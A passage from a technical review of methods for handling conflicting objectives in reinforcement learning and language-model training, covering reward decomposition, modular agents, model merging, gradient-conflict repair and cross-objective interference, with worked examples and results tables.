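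The main test is a simulated robot that feeds roaming cats before they wander off. Its score is the number of cats fed minus the number of missed requests. The robot scored 72.5 when every policy had to pay its bid, compared with 51.8 for the best single network trained on all the requests together. It scored only 49.4 when just the winner paid, so the payment rule matters a good deal. In one of two Atari games, most bids were zero and random tie-breaking usually decided which policy had control. The improvement in that game probably came from splitting the task, which the next section examines, rather than from the bids.

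An auction gives control to the subagent with the most to gain, even if several others would together gain more from a different action. Suppose three subagents would each gain 2 if the robot crossed and one would gain 4 if it waited. Adding up their values favours crossing by 6 to 4, but the subagent that gains from waiting wins the auction. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that their robot may chase one cat in urgent need in a corner when it could feed a group elsewhere.

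The auction doesn't remove the problem of scale either. If someone multiplies a policy's rewards by 10, its control gain is ten times as large, so it can profitably bid ten times as much, up to the maximum bid. When Shabadi and Mallik added the goal of keeping the battery charged, they boosted the charging policy's bids by an amount that depended on the battery level. The robot fed more high-priority cats than it did under a single network, and it ran out of charge an average of 0.07 times, compared with 3.81 under the single network. But the designers had again chosen how much one goal should count against another.

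### Goals in strict order

Sometimes a designer doesn't want any exchange rate between goals. Under a strict or *lexicographic* order, a lower goal matters only in choosing between actions that are equally good for the higher ones. Words in a dictionary are ordered this way, with the second letters mattering only if the first letters match. A weighted sum can't guarantee such an order, because a large enough gain in speed will outweigh a loss of safety, whatever finite weight safety is given. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single numerical reward can represent an agent's preferences, and an ordered list of utilities is needed instead. Such an agent can still act optimally based only on its current state.

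Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, build a strict order into the sum of Q-values. An action is acceptable to goal i if its Q-value is within a margin εᵢ of the best available. Let cᵢ be 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for all others. The total for an action is then

Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a).

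The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity. An action that scores 0 on any higher goal can therefore never be chosen, and the lowest goal determines the choice among the rest. The total is still a single number, but unlike an ordinary reward, minus infinity can't be offset by other benefits.

Suppose the robot at the kerb can also creep forward, safety comes first, and the margin is 0.5.

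| Action | Safety | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2 | 8 | −∞ |
| Creep forward | 5.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The robot creeps forward, the compromise that scheduling rules out. Multiplying the speed values by 100 wouldn't change this, but multiplying the safety values by 10 would, because creeping would then score 2 points below waiting on safety, which is more than the margin allows. The designer must therefore choose the margin in the units of the higher goal. The margin also applies at every step, so small losses can add up. With a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 0.5 allows a total loss of up to 5.

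The method learns the most important goal first, then trains each lower goal using only the actions the higher ones allow. Training for each goal also rewards the agent for keeping many good actions open, since the lower goals are limited to what is left. In simulated robot control, the method kept to the priorities throughout learning, while the methods Rietz and colleagues compared it with traded the goals off against each other. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed another method for continuous movement, which avoids hand-tuned thresholds and outperformed earlier methods of this kind in two-dimensional navigation.

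*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder form of priority. A robot's reward often combines task terms, such as running forwards, with "regularisers" that discourage wasted energy or jerky movement. The method estimates the value of each term separately and works out how each would change the policy. Each change is a direction in a space with one dimension per adjustable number in the network. Two terms conflict if their directions are more than 90° apart, because a small step that improves one then worsens the other. This is close to the definition of goal conflict given at the start, applied to training.

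When a task term conflicts with a regulariser, the method removes the part of the regulariser's change that opposes the task. If the task term's change is (2, 0) and the regulariser's is (−1, 1), the method turns the regulariser's change into (0, 1), and the combined step becomes (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). The robot still learns to save energy, but without working against running. When two task terms conflict, the method adjusts both.

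Across 13 standard robot tasks, the final reward was 4.6% higher on average than with ordinary training, with two humanoid robots accounting for most of that gain. The improvement tended to be larger on tasks with more conflict (rank correlation 0.74). Adding two sets of tasks with extra goals raised the average improvement to 9.5%, mainly because of a 79.7% improvement in humanoid running.

Munn and colleagues also tested which part of the method helped. Estimating each term's value separately, without changing how the terms combined, improved performance by only 0.21% overall. Resolving conflicts without giving the task priority improved it by 1.86%. Splitting the reward exposed the conflicts, but most of the benefit came from a rule for settling them. The method couldn't reconcile incompatible goals, such as taking long strides and using as little energy as possible.

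### Seeing the trade-offs

Separate Q-values also let people see why an agent prefers one action to another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues subtract one action's Q-value from the other's for each part of the reward. For the robot at the kerb, subtracting the Q-values for crossing from those for waiting gives +4 for safety, −3 for speed and 0 for battery. A person can see that the robot prefers to wait because the gain in safety is larger than the loss in speed.

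A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens the list when there are many parts. Suppose the differences are +6 for safety, +3 for comfort, +1 for noise, −6.5 for speed and −0.5 for battery. The disadvantages add up to 7, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is safety and comfort, which add up to 9. To show that both are necessary, the explanation also includes speed, because its loss of 6.5 exceeds the 6 that would remain without comfort, the smaller of the two advantages. It leaves out noise and battery.

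Such an explanation is misleading if the Q-values are wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent with egocentric planning in a small grid where it could collect gold or end the game by taking treasure. The agent stopped next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its treasure Q-values were calculated as if it would take the treasure one step later, and its gold Q-values as if it would collect gold first. The total value of walking into the wall included both rewards, although the agent could not follow both plans, as in the two-goal example.

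Sarsa avoids this, but its values describe an agent that still takes random actions to explore, not the agent people will use. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore update every part using the action with the highest total value, the same rule as empathic planning. They prove that each part then converges to its correct value under the best policy, provided the values fit in a table.

The researchers also found problems in agents that performed well. In a simulated moon landing, designers had added shaping rewards for moving slowly and approaching the landing pad, to guide the agent while it learned. The trained agent landed safely, but these rewards almost entirely determined its decisions, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. Someone watching it land would have no reason to suspect this. In an agent with egocentric planning, some parts that could only receive penalties had large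 positive Q-values. This discrepancy led the researchers to an error that the training software was amplifying.

People without access to the training process can also use this information. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants to work out the priorities of agents that drove on a highway or played Pac-Man. Bar charts of the separate Q-values helped participants more than a selection of important moments, and seeing both the charts and the moments helped further when two priorities were close. However, each part of these agents learned as if it would control the later actions, so the charts can show which rewards weigh most in a decision but still overstate the rewards the agent will go on to collect.

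*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists ten works that explain an agent's decisions by the rewards it expects. Newer methods add detail or save labour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each part of the expected reward by time, which would show whether a robot expects to lose charge in the next minute or at the end of its shift. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a reward function's code so that it returns each component separately with a short name.

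All these methods need a reward that somebody can divide into meaningful parts. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to train agents to find the parts themselves. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, one part came to represent rescuing divers and refilling oxygen at the surface, and the other came to represent shooting sharks. When Lin and colleagues let the shark part control the submarine alone, it soon ran out of oxygen. The split matches the game well, but the training method explicitly encourages the parts to prefer actions with different results. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how much the agent's goals conflicted before the split.

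## Do separately trained parts conflict less than one network?

A designer who has split a reward into parts can train one network on all of them together, which researchers call monolithic training. In modular training, each goal has its own network, and an arbitrator combines the networks' recommendations when the agent acts. Modular agents often score higher, but not necessarily because they have less conflict.

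### Four needs in a grid world

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training in an agent with four bodily needs, such as water and glucose. The agent moves around a grid where the resource for each need is most plentiful in a different place. Each need has a level that starts at 0.5, falls by 0.004 at every step and has a target of 5. Standing near one resource raises its level while the other three fall, so the agent can't stay in one place. It sees the squares around it and the levels of all four needs.

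One agent was a single deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each move. The other had four smaller networks with the same view of the grid, each rewarded only for its own need. This agent added up their Q-values and usually took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters and learned over one continuous run of 30,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents the discount factor that worked best for the single network, so the tuning didn't favour the modular agent.

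Learning agents usually need a period of random moves to explore their surroundings. The single network did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single network with only one step. It also brought its needs to a stable level sooner, while the single network overshot.

At step 15,000 the researchers fixed one need at 20, a level neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three needs stable, but the single network lost control of them and showed no clear recovery in the second half of the run.

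Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module helps the others explore. When the food network determines the agent's action, the agent goes to places where the water network would not have sent it, and both networks learn from the experience. This is a hypothesis, because they didn't measure how often the modules disagreed.

The two agents also had different reward formulas, which may explain part of the difference in recovery. Let d₁ to d₄ be the distances of the four needs from their targets. The single network received reward for reducing √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), while each module received reward for reducing the square of its own distance. If one need is 1 away from its target and the rest are on target, correcting it gives a reward of 1 under either formula. But if another need is held 15 away, the same correction still gives the module 1 and gives the single network only √50,626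 − √50,625, or about 0.002. The clamp removed nearly all of the single network's reward for correcting the other needs. A single network rewarded for reducing the plain sum of squares would avoid this problem, and testing one would show how much of the advantage comes from separate networks.

The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents coped well when the environment kept changing, and they kept meeting their needs as the number of needs grew. Supporting analysis pointed to built-in exploration and a more efficient representation of the world as the causes. For example, a network trained only to meet the need for water can ignore much of the information relevant to food.

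This doesn't mean that the modular agent's goals conflicted less. The resources lay in different places for both agents, so a step towards water was often a step away from food. The single network's reward settled these conflicts before the network learned any Q-values. The modular agent's networks could keep favouring different moves, so the agent had to resolve the conflict at each step by adding up their Q-values. If the exploration hypothesis is right, the agent did better partly because of this disagreement. The researchers could have measured it as the gap described earlier, between the sum of the modules' best Q-values and the best total for any single move.

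*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites both studies as support for keeping objectives separate instead of combining them into one number. But the 2022 agent did combine them when it added up the Q-values. Its success is evidence for learning the values separately, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without a common scale. A common scale was easy to find in this test because all four needs had the same target, starting level and rate of decline, unlike objectives such as speed, safety and battery charge.

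### Modules for goals and modules for computations

Some modular agents divide up the work of pursuing a single goal. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained agents to steer towards a target that disappears after 0.3 seconds, using only noisy cues about their own movement. Such an agent has to estimate its position relative to the target, judge how good an action would be, and choose one.

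The agent has two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates their value. In the "holistic" version, a single module does all the computing for each network. In the modular version, a module with memory estimates the agent's position and passes the estimate to a second module, which has no memory. To keep the value calculation out of the first module, the researchers gave information about the action being considered only to the second.

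Agents with a modular value network reached near-perfect accuracy after less training, and their results varied less across eight training runs. The fully modular agent also performed better when the researchers changed the sensitivity of its joystick or pushed it off course. But every version had only one goal, stopping at the target, so the modules had no goal conflict to reduce. A delivery robot with separate modules for mapping and steering would still have to choose between speed and safety, since both goals depend on both modules.

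### A separate output head for each objective

A language model can be partly separated by objective. Its output head is the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave a model one head per objective on top of a shared network. They trained it on pairs of answers in which one answer was better for a particular objective, and used each pair to update that objective's head and the shared network.

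When the model generates text, the arbitrator takes a weighted average of the heads' scores. This is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, the rule that Lee, Kondor and Ngo studied for subagents. Their result for two outcomes therefore applies here. If two heads disagree about a yes-or-no question, averaging can't benefit both.

The table shows helpfulness and honesty scores on general preference data and on a harder test set where the two objectives favoured different answers.

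| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness, conflicting data | Honesty, conflicting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head, all pairs pooled | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| One head, weighted objectives | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Separately trained models, merged | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Helpfulness head alone | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Honesty head alone | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.605 | 0.360 |
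| All heads averaged | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Pooling did badly on the conflicting data, where it trains the same head to score answer A above B and B above A. Using a single head with explicit weights for the objectives avoided nearly all of this damage, so most of it came from the contradictory labels and little from sharing a network. Separate heads added a small improvement in honesty. The heads still conflicted, since each scored best on its own objective and their average fell in between.

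The results were mixed in a test on tutoring dialogues, where the averaged heads scored slightly higher on engagement than a single head trained on pooled data (0.451 against 0.446) but lower on accuracy (0.689 against 0.704). Using two heads made the model only about 13% slower to respond and added 7% to its memory use.

### Updates at right angles

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep one network but try to give each objective its own part of the space of possible weight changes. They first train the model for harmlessness and identify which directions of weight change matter most for harmless behaviour. They then train it for helpfulness only in directions orthogonal (at right angles) to those. They call the result "theoretically guaranteed conflict elimination".

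The proofs guarantee much less than that. One theorem is about the size of the weight changes. If training for one objective changes two weights by (3, 0) and training for another changes them by (0, 4), the squared length of the combined change is 9 + 16 = 25, so neither change cancels the other. This is Pythagoras's theorem, and it holds however the changes affect the model's behaviour.

Another theorem concerns a harmlessness score g, where higher is better. For a small change Δ in the weights θ, the score changes by approximately

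slope · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where H describes how the score curves. If the slope lies entirely within the protected directions, the first term is zero for any orthogonal change. The theorem then states that

g(θ + Δ) − g(θ) ≤ ½ λ‖Δ‖²,

where λ is the largest curvature outside the protected directions. Since higher scores are better, this limits how much harmlessness can *rise*. The proof excludes a fall only by assuming that the score never curves downwards. But after training for harmlessness, the score should be near a peak, where it does curve downwards and a step away can lower it. With the sign of the curvature reversed, the same algebra would limit the loss, which is probably the intention, since Lin, Xu and colleagues describe the result as keeping "safety drift" bounded. Even then, it would hold only for steps small enough for the approximation to work.

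The proof also covers only the case where the protected directions are those in which the harmlessness score curves most. The method instead picks directions by how strongly they affect the output of the model's layers, and the proof does not show that these are the same directions. The method also allows some loss by design, since by default it has to preserve only two thirds of the original reward on harmlessness examples.

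The experiments show a large reduction in conflict but not its elimination:

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness at right angles | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness at right angles | 92.7% | 61.9% |

When OrthAlign trained the model for harmlessness first and helpfulness second, the model kept nearly all of its harmlessness. In the reverse order, its win rate for helpfulness was 15 points lower than after training for helpfulness alone, even though the method was then supposed to protect helpfulness. Across three objectives, OrthAlign still had the highest average score in all four comparisons with other methods, by 3 to 6 points.

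Orthogonal weight changes can interfere because a model's behaviour depends on its weights in combination. Suppose one engineer raises only a delivery robot's top speed and another raises only its maximum load. The two changes are orthogonal, and each may be safe alone, but a robot that is both faster and more heavily loaded may not stop in time.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, found a similar problem with LoRA modules, which are compact sets of changes added to a model. For example, one module might teach an image generator an object and another a style. The researchers forced the modules to be strictly orthogonal, but this didn't separate the two concepts as earlier work had suggested. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.001 between updates trained for different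 base models, where 0 means a right angle, but also warns that this alone doesn't establish that the updates work independently.

*Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) uses a condition closer to the model's behaviour. An update doesn't interfere with an earlier task if it has no effect on any of the internal signals that the task's inputs produce. With enough varied inputs, those signals can point in every direction, and then only an update of zero would meet the condition. The method therefore minimizes interference rather than trying to eliminate it.

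### Merging separately trained models

A developer can also train a full copy of a model for each objective and combine the copies afterwards. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) on five skills: maths, science, coding, following instructions and using software tools. They trained an expert for each skill, then compared three ways to get one model with all five. Merging adds 60% of each expert's weight changes to the original model. Mixed training trains one model on all the data, without using the experts. Distillation trains one model to imitate the relevant expert on each prompt.

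| Method | Average score, 4 billion parameters | Average score, 8 billion parameters | Hard instruction test, 4 billion parameters | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate experts | 63.9 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 1 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 53.7 | 41.0 | About 1 |
| Mixed training | 62.3 | 54.6 | 39.8 | About 0.6 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 47.3 | Up to 1.2 |

The averages are close despite a large loss in instruction following. The experts' weight changes for maths, science and coding point partly in the same direction, so they reinforce each other when added. The changes for instruction following are nearly orthogonal to the rest, so they get little reinforcement. On the hard instruction test, the merged model kept 57% of the expert's gain at the smaller size and 66% at the larger, close to the 60% of the weight changes that merging retained. Near-orthogonality didn't prevent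 this loss. Instruction training also made the smaller model worse at using tools, even though the changes for those two skills were nearly orthogonal.

Other comparisons disagree about how much skills interfere. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that mixed training matched separate training followed by merging, with about 58% of the computing time. It also reports little interference between skills and some mutual benefit. But *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that a model trained on four domains together did much worse than separately trained models in some of them. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by training each branch on a mixture of data before merging.

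Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are more likely to conflict than skills such as maths and coding. For example, a model may avoid a harmful topic by giving a false answer. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 ways of merging models with three ways of mixing data for these three objectives. The paper's own merging method, which filters out noisy weight changes, did 2–5% better than mixing data and 1–3% better than other merging methods. In Shen and colleagues' test, a simpler merging method scored lower than a single model with weighted objectives on the general data, by 0.005 for helpfulness and 0.026 for honesty. Whether merging does better therefore depends on the merging method and the alternative it is compared with.

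### What separation costs

Separately trained parts often each have to learn the same things. All four networks in the grid world received the whole view, so each had to learn to read the same map. What one part learns also doesn't help the others. Wu and colleagues found that training on maths raised scores on a science test by about 5 points, almost as much as training on science did. A science expert trained alone doesn't get that gain from maths.

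Someone also has to design the arbitrator. Adding up Q-values works only if every module scores the same actions, and modules that control different outputs don't. *Project Sid* (2024), a simulation of many AI agents living together, ran each agent's modules at the same time, and agents would say one thing and do another. The developers added a central controller that makes the main decisions and passes them to the speech and movement modules. This made the agents more coherent by reducing the modules' independence.

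Separately trained parts also don't always stay separate. In the navigation agent, the researchers could confine the value calculation to one module but could not confine the choice of action, which could spread across both. Separate output heads still depend on a shared network, which training on each objective changes. Lin, Xu and colleagues point out that directions with almost no effect on harmlessness at first can begin to matter once later training strengthens them.

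The evidence also covers a narrow range of model sizes. The grid-world agents had about a million parameters, and the language-model comparisons stop at about 8 billion. No study directly compares the two approaches in the much larger models that leading companies deploy, let alone measures conflict between goals as well as performance. Results at smaller sizes don't reliably predict results at larger ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, merging scored 1.4 points higher than mixed training at 4 billion parameters and 0.9 points lower at 8 billion. The smaller model was also a newer version, so the reversal may not be due to size.

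## How far can training reduce interference between a language model's objectives?

Developers usually train a language model on all its objectives at once. Separate reward functions score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, brevity and safety, and training combines the scores into one number. This often makes the model better at some objectives and worse at others, which is known as cross-objective interference. Some interference is unavoidable because, in general, no single policy maximizes every reward (*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, 2026). The rest comes from how training combines the rewards, and a better method might remove it.

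### Conflicting gradients

An objective's gradient is the direction of weight change that improves the objective fastest, and its length is the rate of improvement. As with the robot rewards described earlier, two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90° (a negative cosine).

Suppose a model has only two adjustable weights. The gradient for brevity is (4, 0) and the gradient for accuracy is (−1, 1), so the angle between them is 135°. Their average is (1.5, 0.5). A small step in that direction improves brevity but reduces accuracy, because the brevity gradient is longer and outweighs the accuracy gradient in the average.

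Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a repair called PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

and likewise for g₂. In the example, the gradients become (2, 2) and (0, 1), with an average of (1, 1.5). Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

A year later, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed CAGrad in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*. CAGrad considers the updates inside a circle centred on the average gradient g₀, with a radius of c times the length of g₀, and picks the one that gives the least-improved objective the largest gain. The table shows how fast each objective changes under the three updates.

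| Update | Direction | Brevity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.5, 0.5) | +6 | −1 |
| PCGrad | (1, 1.5) | +4 | +0.5 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.94, 1.06) | +3.8 | +0.1 |

PCGrad can stop at any point where no objective can improve without another getting worse, even if that point heavily favors one objective. CAGrad keeps its update close enough to the average gradient that, for c below 1, it stops only where no small step would improve the average loss. Both methods change the update but not the conflict between the gradients it is computed from, so two gradients 135° apart are still 135° apart after either method is applied.

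Yu and colleagues expected conflicting gradients to cause trouble when one is also much longer than the other and the objectives curve sharply, because a step would then improve the dominant objective less, and harm the other more, than one would estimate from the gradients. They didn't think conflict was harmful by itself, since following the average gradient is a sensible way to improve the average of the objectives. On a difficult set of reinforcement-learning tasks, PCGrad improved performance by more than 30 percentage points.

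Later comparisons were less favourable to the complex methods. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the objectives worked as well or better once they applied the standard techniques for stabilizing training. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that a weighted sum with suitable weights could match the complex methods across language and vision tasks, though searching for those weights took a prohibitive amount of computation. Neither comparison involved large language models. The complex methods need a separate gradient for every objective, and *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes holding all of these in memory as prohibitive for models that large.

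### Interference without conflicting gradients

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining objectives in language models. Five combine the rewards, for example with fixed equal weights or weights that change during training. The other four, including MGDA, a forerunner of CAGrad, combine the gradients.

In the main experiment, small models learned to solve maths problems using three rewards, each either 0 or 1. The accuracy reward required a correct final answer, and the clarity reward required visible steps and a marked final answer. The conciseness reward required a response shorter than the average of all the model's responses so far in training, so the threshold fell as the model wrote shorter responses.

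A drop in one objective from its peak counts as interference if it exceeds both random noise and 15% of that objective's range while another objective improves. Lu and Jiang tested the nine methods and one of their own on three models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only fixed equal weights caused interference.

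Accuracy might have fallen simply because this kind of training is unstable. To check, Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model on each reward separately.

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

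Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when it was the only reward, compared with 0.141 when all three rewards were used, so instability explains less than half of the larger drop.

The pattern also appeared in other tasks and larger models. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, maths accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.74 to 0.51 in Ministral, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 in Qwen3.

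Yet the gradients hardly conflicted. Throughout training, the cosines between them were mostly zero or positive, and they drifted towards zero. PCGrad only changes gradients that conflict, so it would have had little effect.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain interference by looking at the answers a model writes instead of its gradients. In their idealized training step, the probability of each answer y is multiplied by exp(η s(y)) and rescaled so that the total is 1. Here s is the combined score and η is the size of the step. The expected reward for objective m then changes by approximately

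η × Cov(rₘ, s),

averaged over prompts. The covariance is positive if answers with a higher combined score also tend to have a higher reward on objective m. An objective therefore improves if its reward rises and falls with the combined score, and gets worse if the two move in opposite directions.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem in one of two ways. Half the time it writes out the working and gets the right answer, and half the time it makes a short, wrong guess. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and conciseness a weight of 0.6, so the long answer scores 0.4 and the guess scores 0.6. If p is the probability of the guess, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

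p(1 − p) × (accuracy gap) × (score gap) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.05.

With η = 1, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.05 in one step, and the exact calculation gives a fall from 0.5 to 0.450. After ten steps, accuracy falls to 0.12, even though the combined score rises at every step. Swapping the two weights would make the covariance +0.05, and accuracy would rise.

In real training, the law explained some declines but not others. When a model had to follow precise instructions, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts, and it declined. The only other objective to decline was conciseness, which started at its maximum. But on the maths problems, accuracy fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 although its covariance was negative on almost no prompts.

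Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law describing only a single small step. That can't fully explain it, because a series of small gains doesn't add up to a loss. Something outside the law must have reduced accuracy, possibly the fact that real training changes weights shared by all prompts. Reinforcing a short answer to an easy problem may therefore also shorten the answers to hard ones.

In a second analysis, Lu and Jiang examine why models differ. They suggest that training is more likely to stall at a poor compromise if the model rarely writes the best answer to begin with, or if the updates from different parts of an answer cancel out. They offer this mainly as an explanation, since calculating the quantities involved would take too much computation for modern models.

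### Raising the weight of a failing objective

Their remedy, COVER, tracks a running average of each objective's covariance with the training signal. If the average falls below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. The table shows COVER's effect on maths problems with the smaller Qwen2.5 model.

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness |
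|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

At the highest target, the drop in accuracy shrank by about a third. In the programming task, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. Some interference remained in both cases, and the final accuracy of 0.435 is well below the 0.535 the model reached with accuracy as its only reward.

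Part of this improvement comes simply from giving accuracy more weight. The covariance for accuracy normally lies between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reaches a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raises the weight on accuracy at every step whether the covariance rises or falls. Scheduling a steady increase in that weight could have a similar effect. Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights only on the instruction-following task, where COVER scored higher on following instructions than training with its average weights held fixed (0.714 against 0.676), but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

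COVER also failed in several settings. In a summarizing task, the summaries shrank to about four tokens with or without it. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a target of 0.10 roughly halved the drop in accuracy, but a target of 0.40 made the drop larger. When Lu and Jiang trained with GRPO, COVER did no better than equal weights, and all ten methods interfered with accuracy on the smaller Qwen2.5 base model.

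### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO's rescaling of the total reward causes another problem when there are several rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that dividing by the group's standard deviation can erase the difference between a small success and a large one. Suppose the model writes two answers to a prompt and there are two pass-or-fail rewards. If answer A earns neither, answer B gets the same rescaled score whether it earns one or both.

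| Answer B | Total for A | Total for B | GRPO's signal for B | GDPO's signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one | 0 | 1 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Passes both | 0 | 2 | +0.71 | +1.41 |

GRPO gives B the same training signal in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap. GDPO normalizes each reward before adding them up, so passing both counts twice as much as passing one. It then rescales the signals across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable while preserving the difference. MO-GRPO, the method from the translation example, works similarly.

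GDPO doesn't help when the rewards directly oppose each other. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first two pass only one test and the third passes only the other. Every answer's total reward is 1, so GRPO produces no training signal. With equal weights, GDPO's signals also cancel for every answer, although Liu and colleagues write that they would be non-zero. The first reward gives 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second gives −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. *GD²PO* (2026) identifies this cancellation as a weakness of GDPO and responds by discarding answers on which the rewards disagree badly. This keeps those answers from weakening the training signal, but it also means the model learns nothing from the hardest cases.

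GDPO did somewhat better than GRPO on most tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to use software tools reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In maths, the second reward was for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition.

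| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With ordinary rewards, both methods made the model much briefer but less accurate. Reducing the weight on length to three quarters or a half made little difference, because the length reward was much easier to earn than the accuracy reward. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, because it removed the incentive to be short and wrong. In the two-answer example above, the wrong guess would then score 0 instead of 0.6, and the covariance for accuracy would rise from −0.05 to +0.10.

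Other work supports changing the reward instead of its weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on training language models, found that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a simpler baseline, and concludes that secondary rewards should count only when the answer is correct. This is weak evidence against GDPO, because one of the four runs was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that should usually be brief but must answer at more length when a question requires several steps. Training on pairs in which the briefer answer was preferred cut its ability to link steps by nearly a third. A reward that depended on the type of question improved all four measured abilities.

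### Gradient repair in language models

Many developers train on preferences without a reward function, by showing the model pairs of answers and making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt CAGrad to this kind of training in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. The user chooses a weight for each objective, and the weighted gradient replaces the average gradient used in CAGrad.

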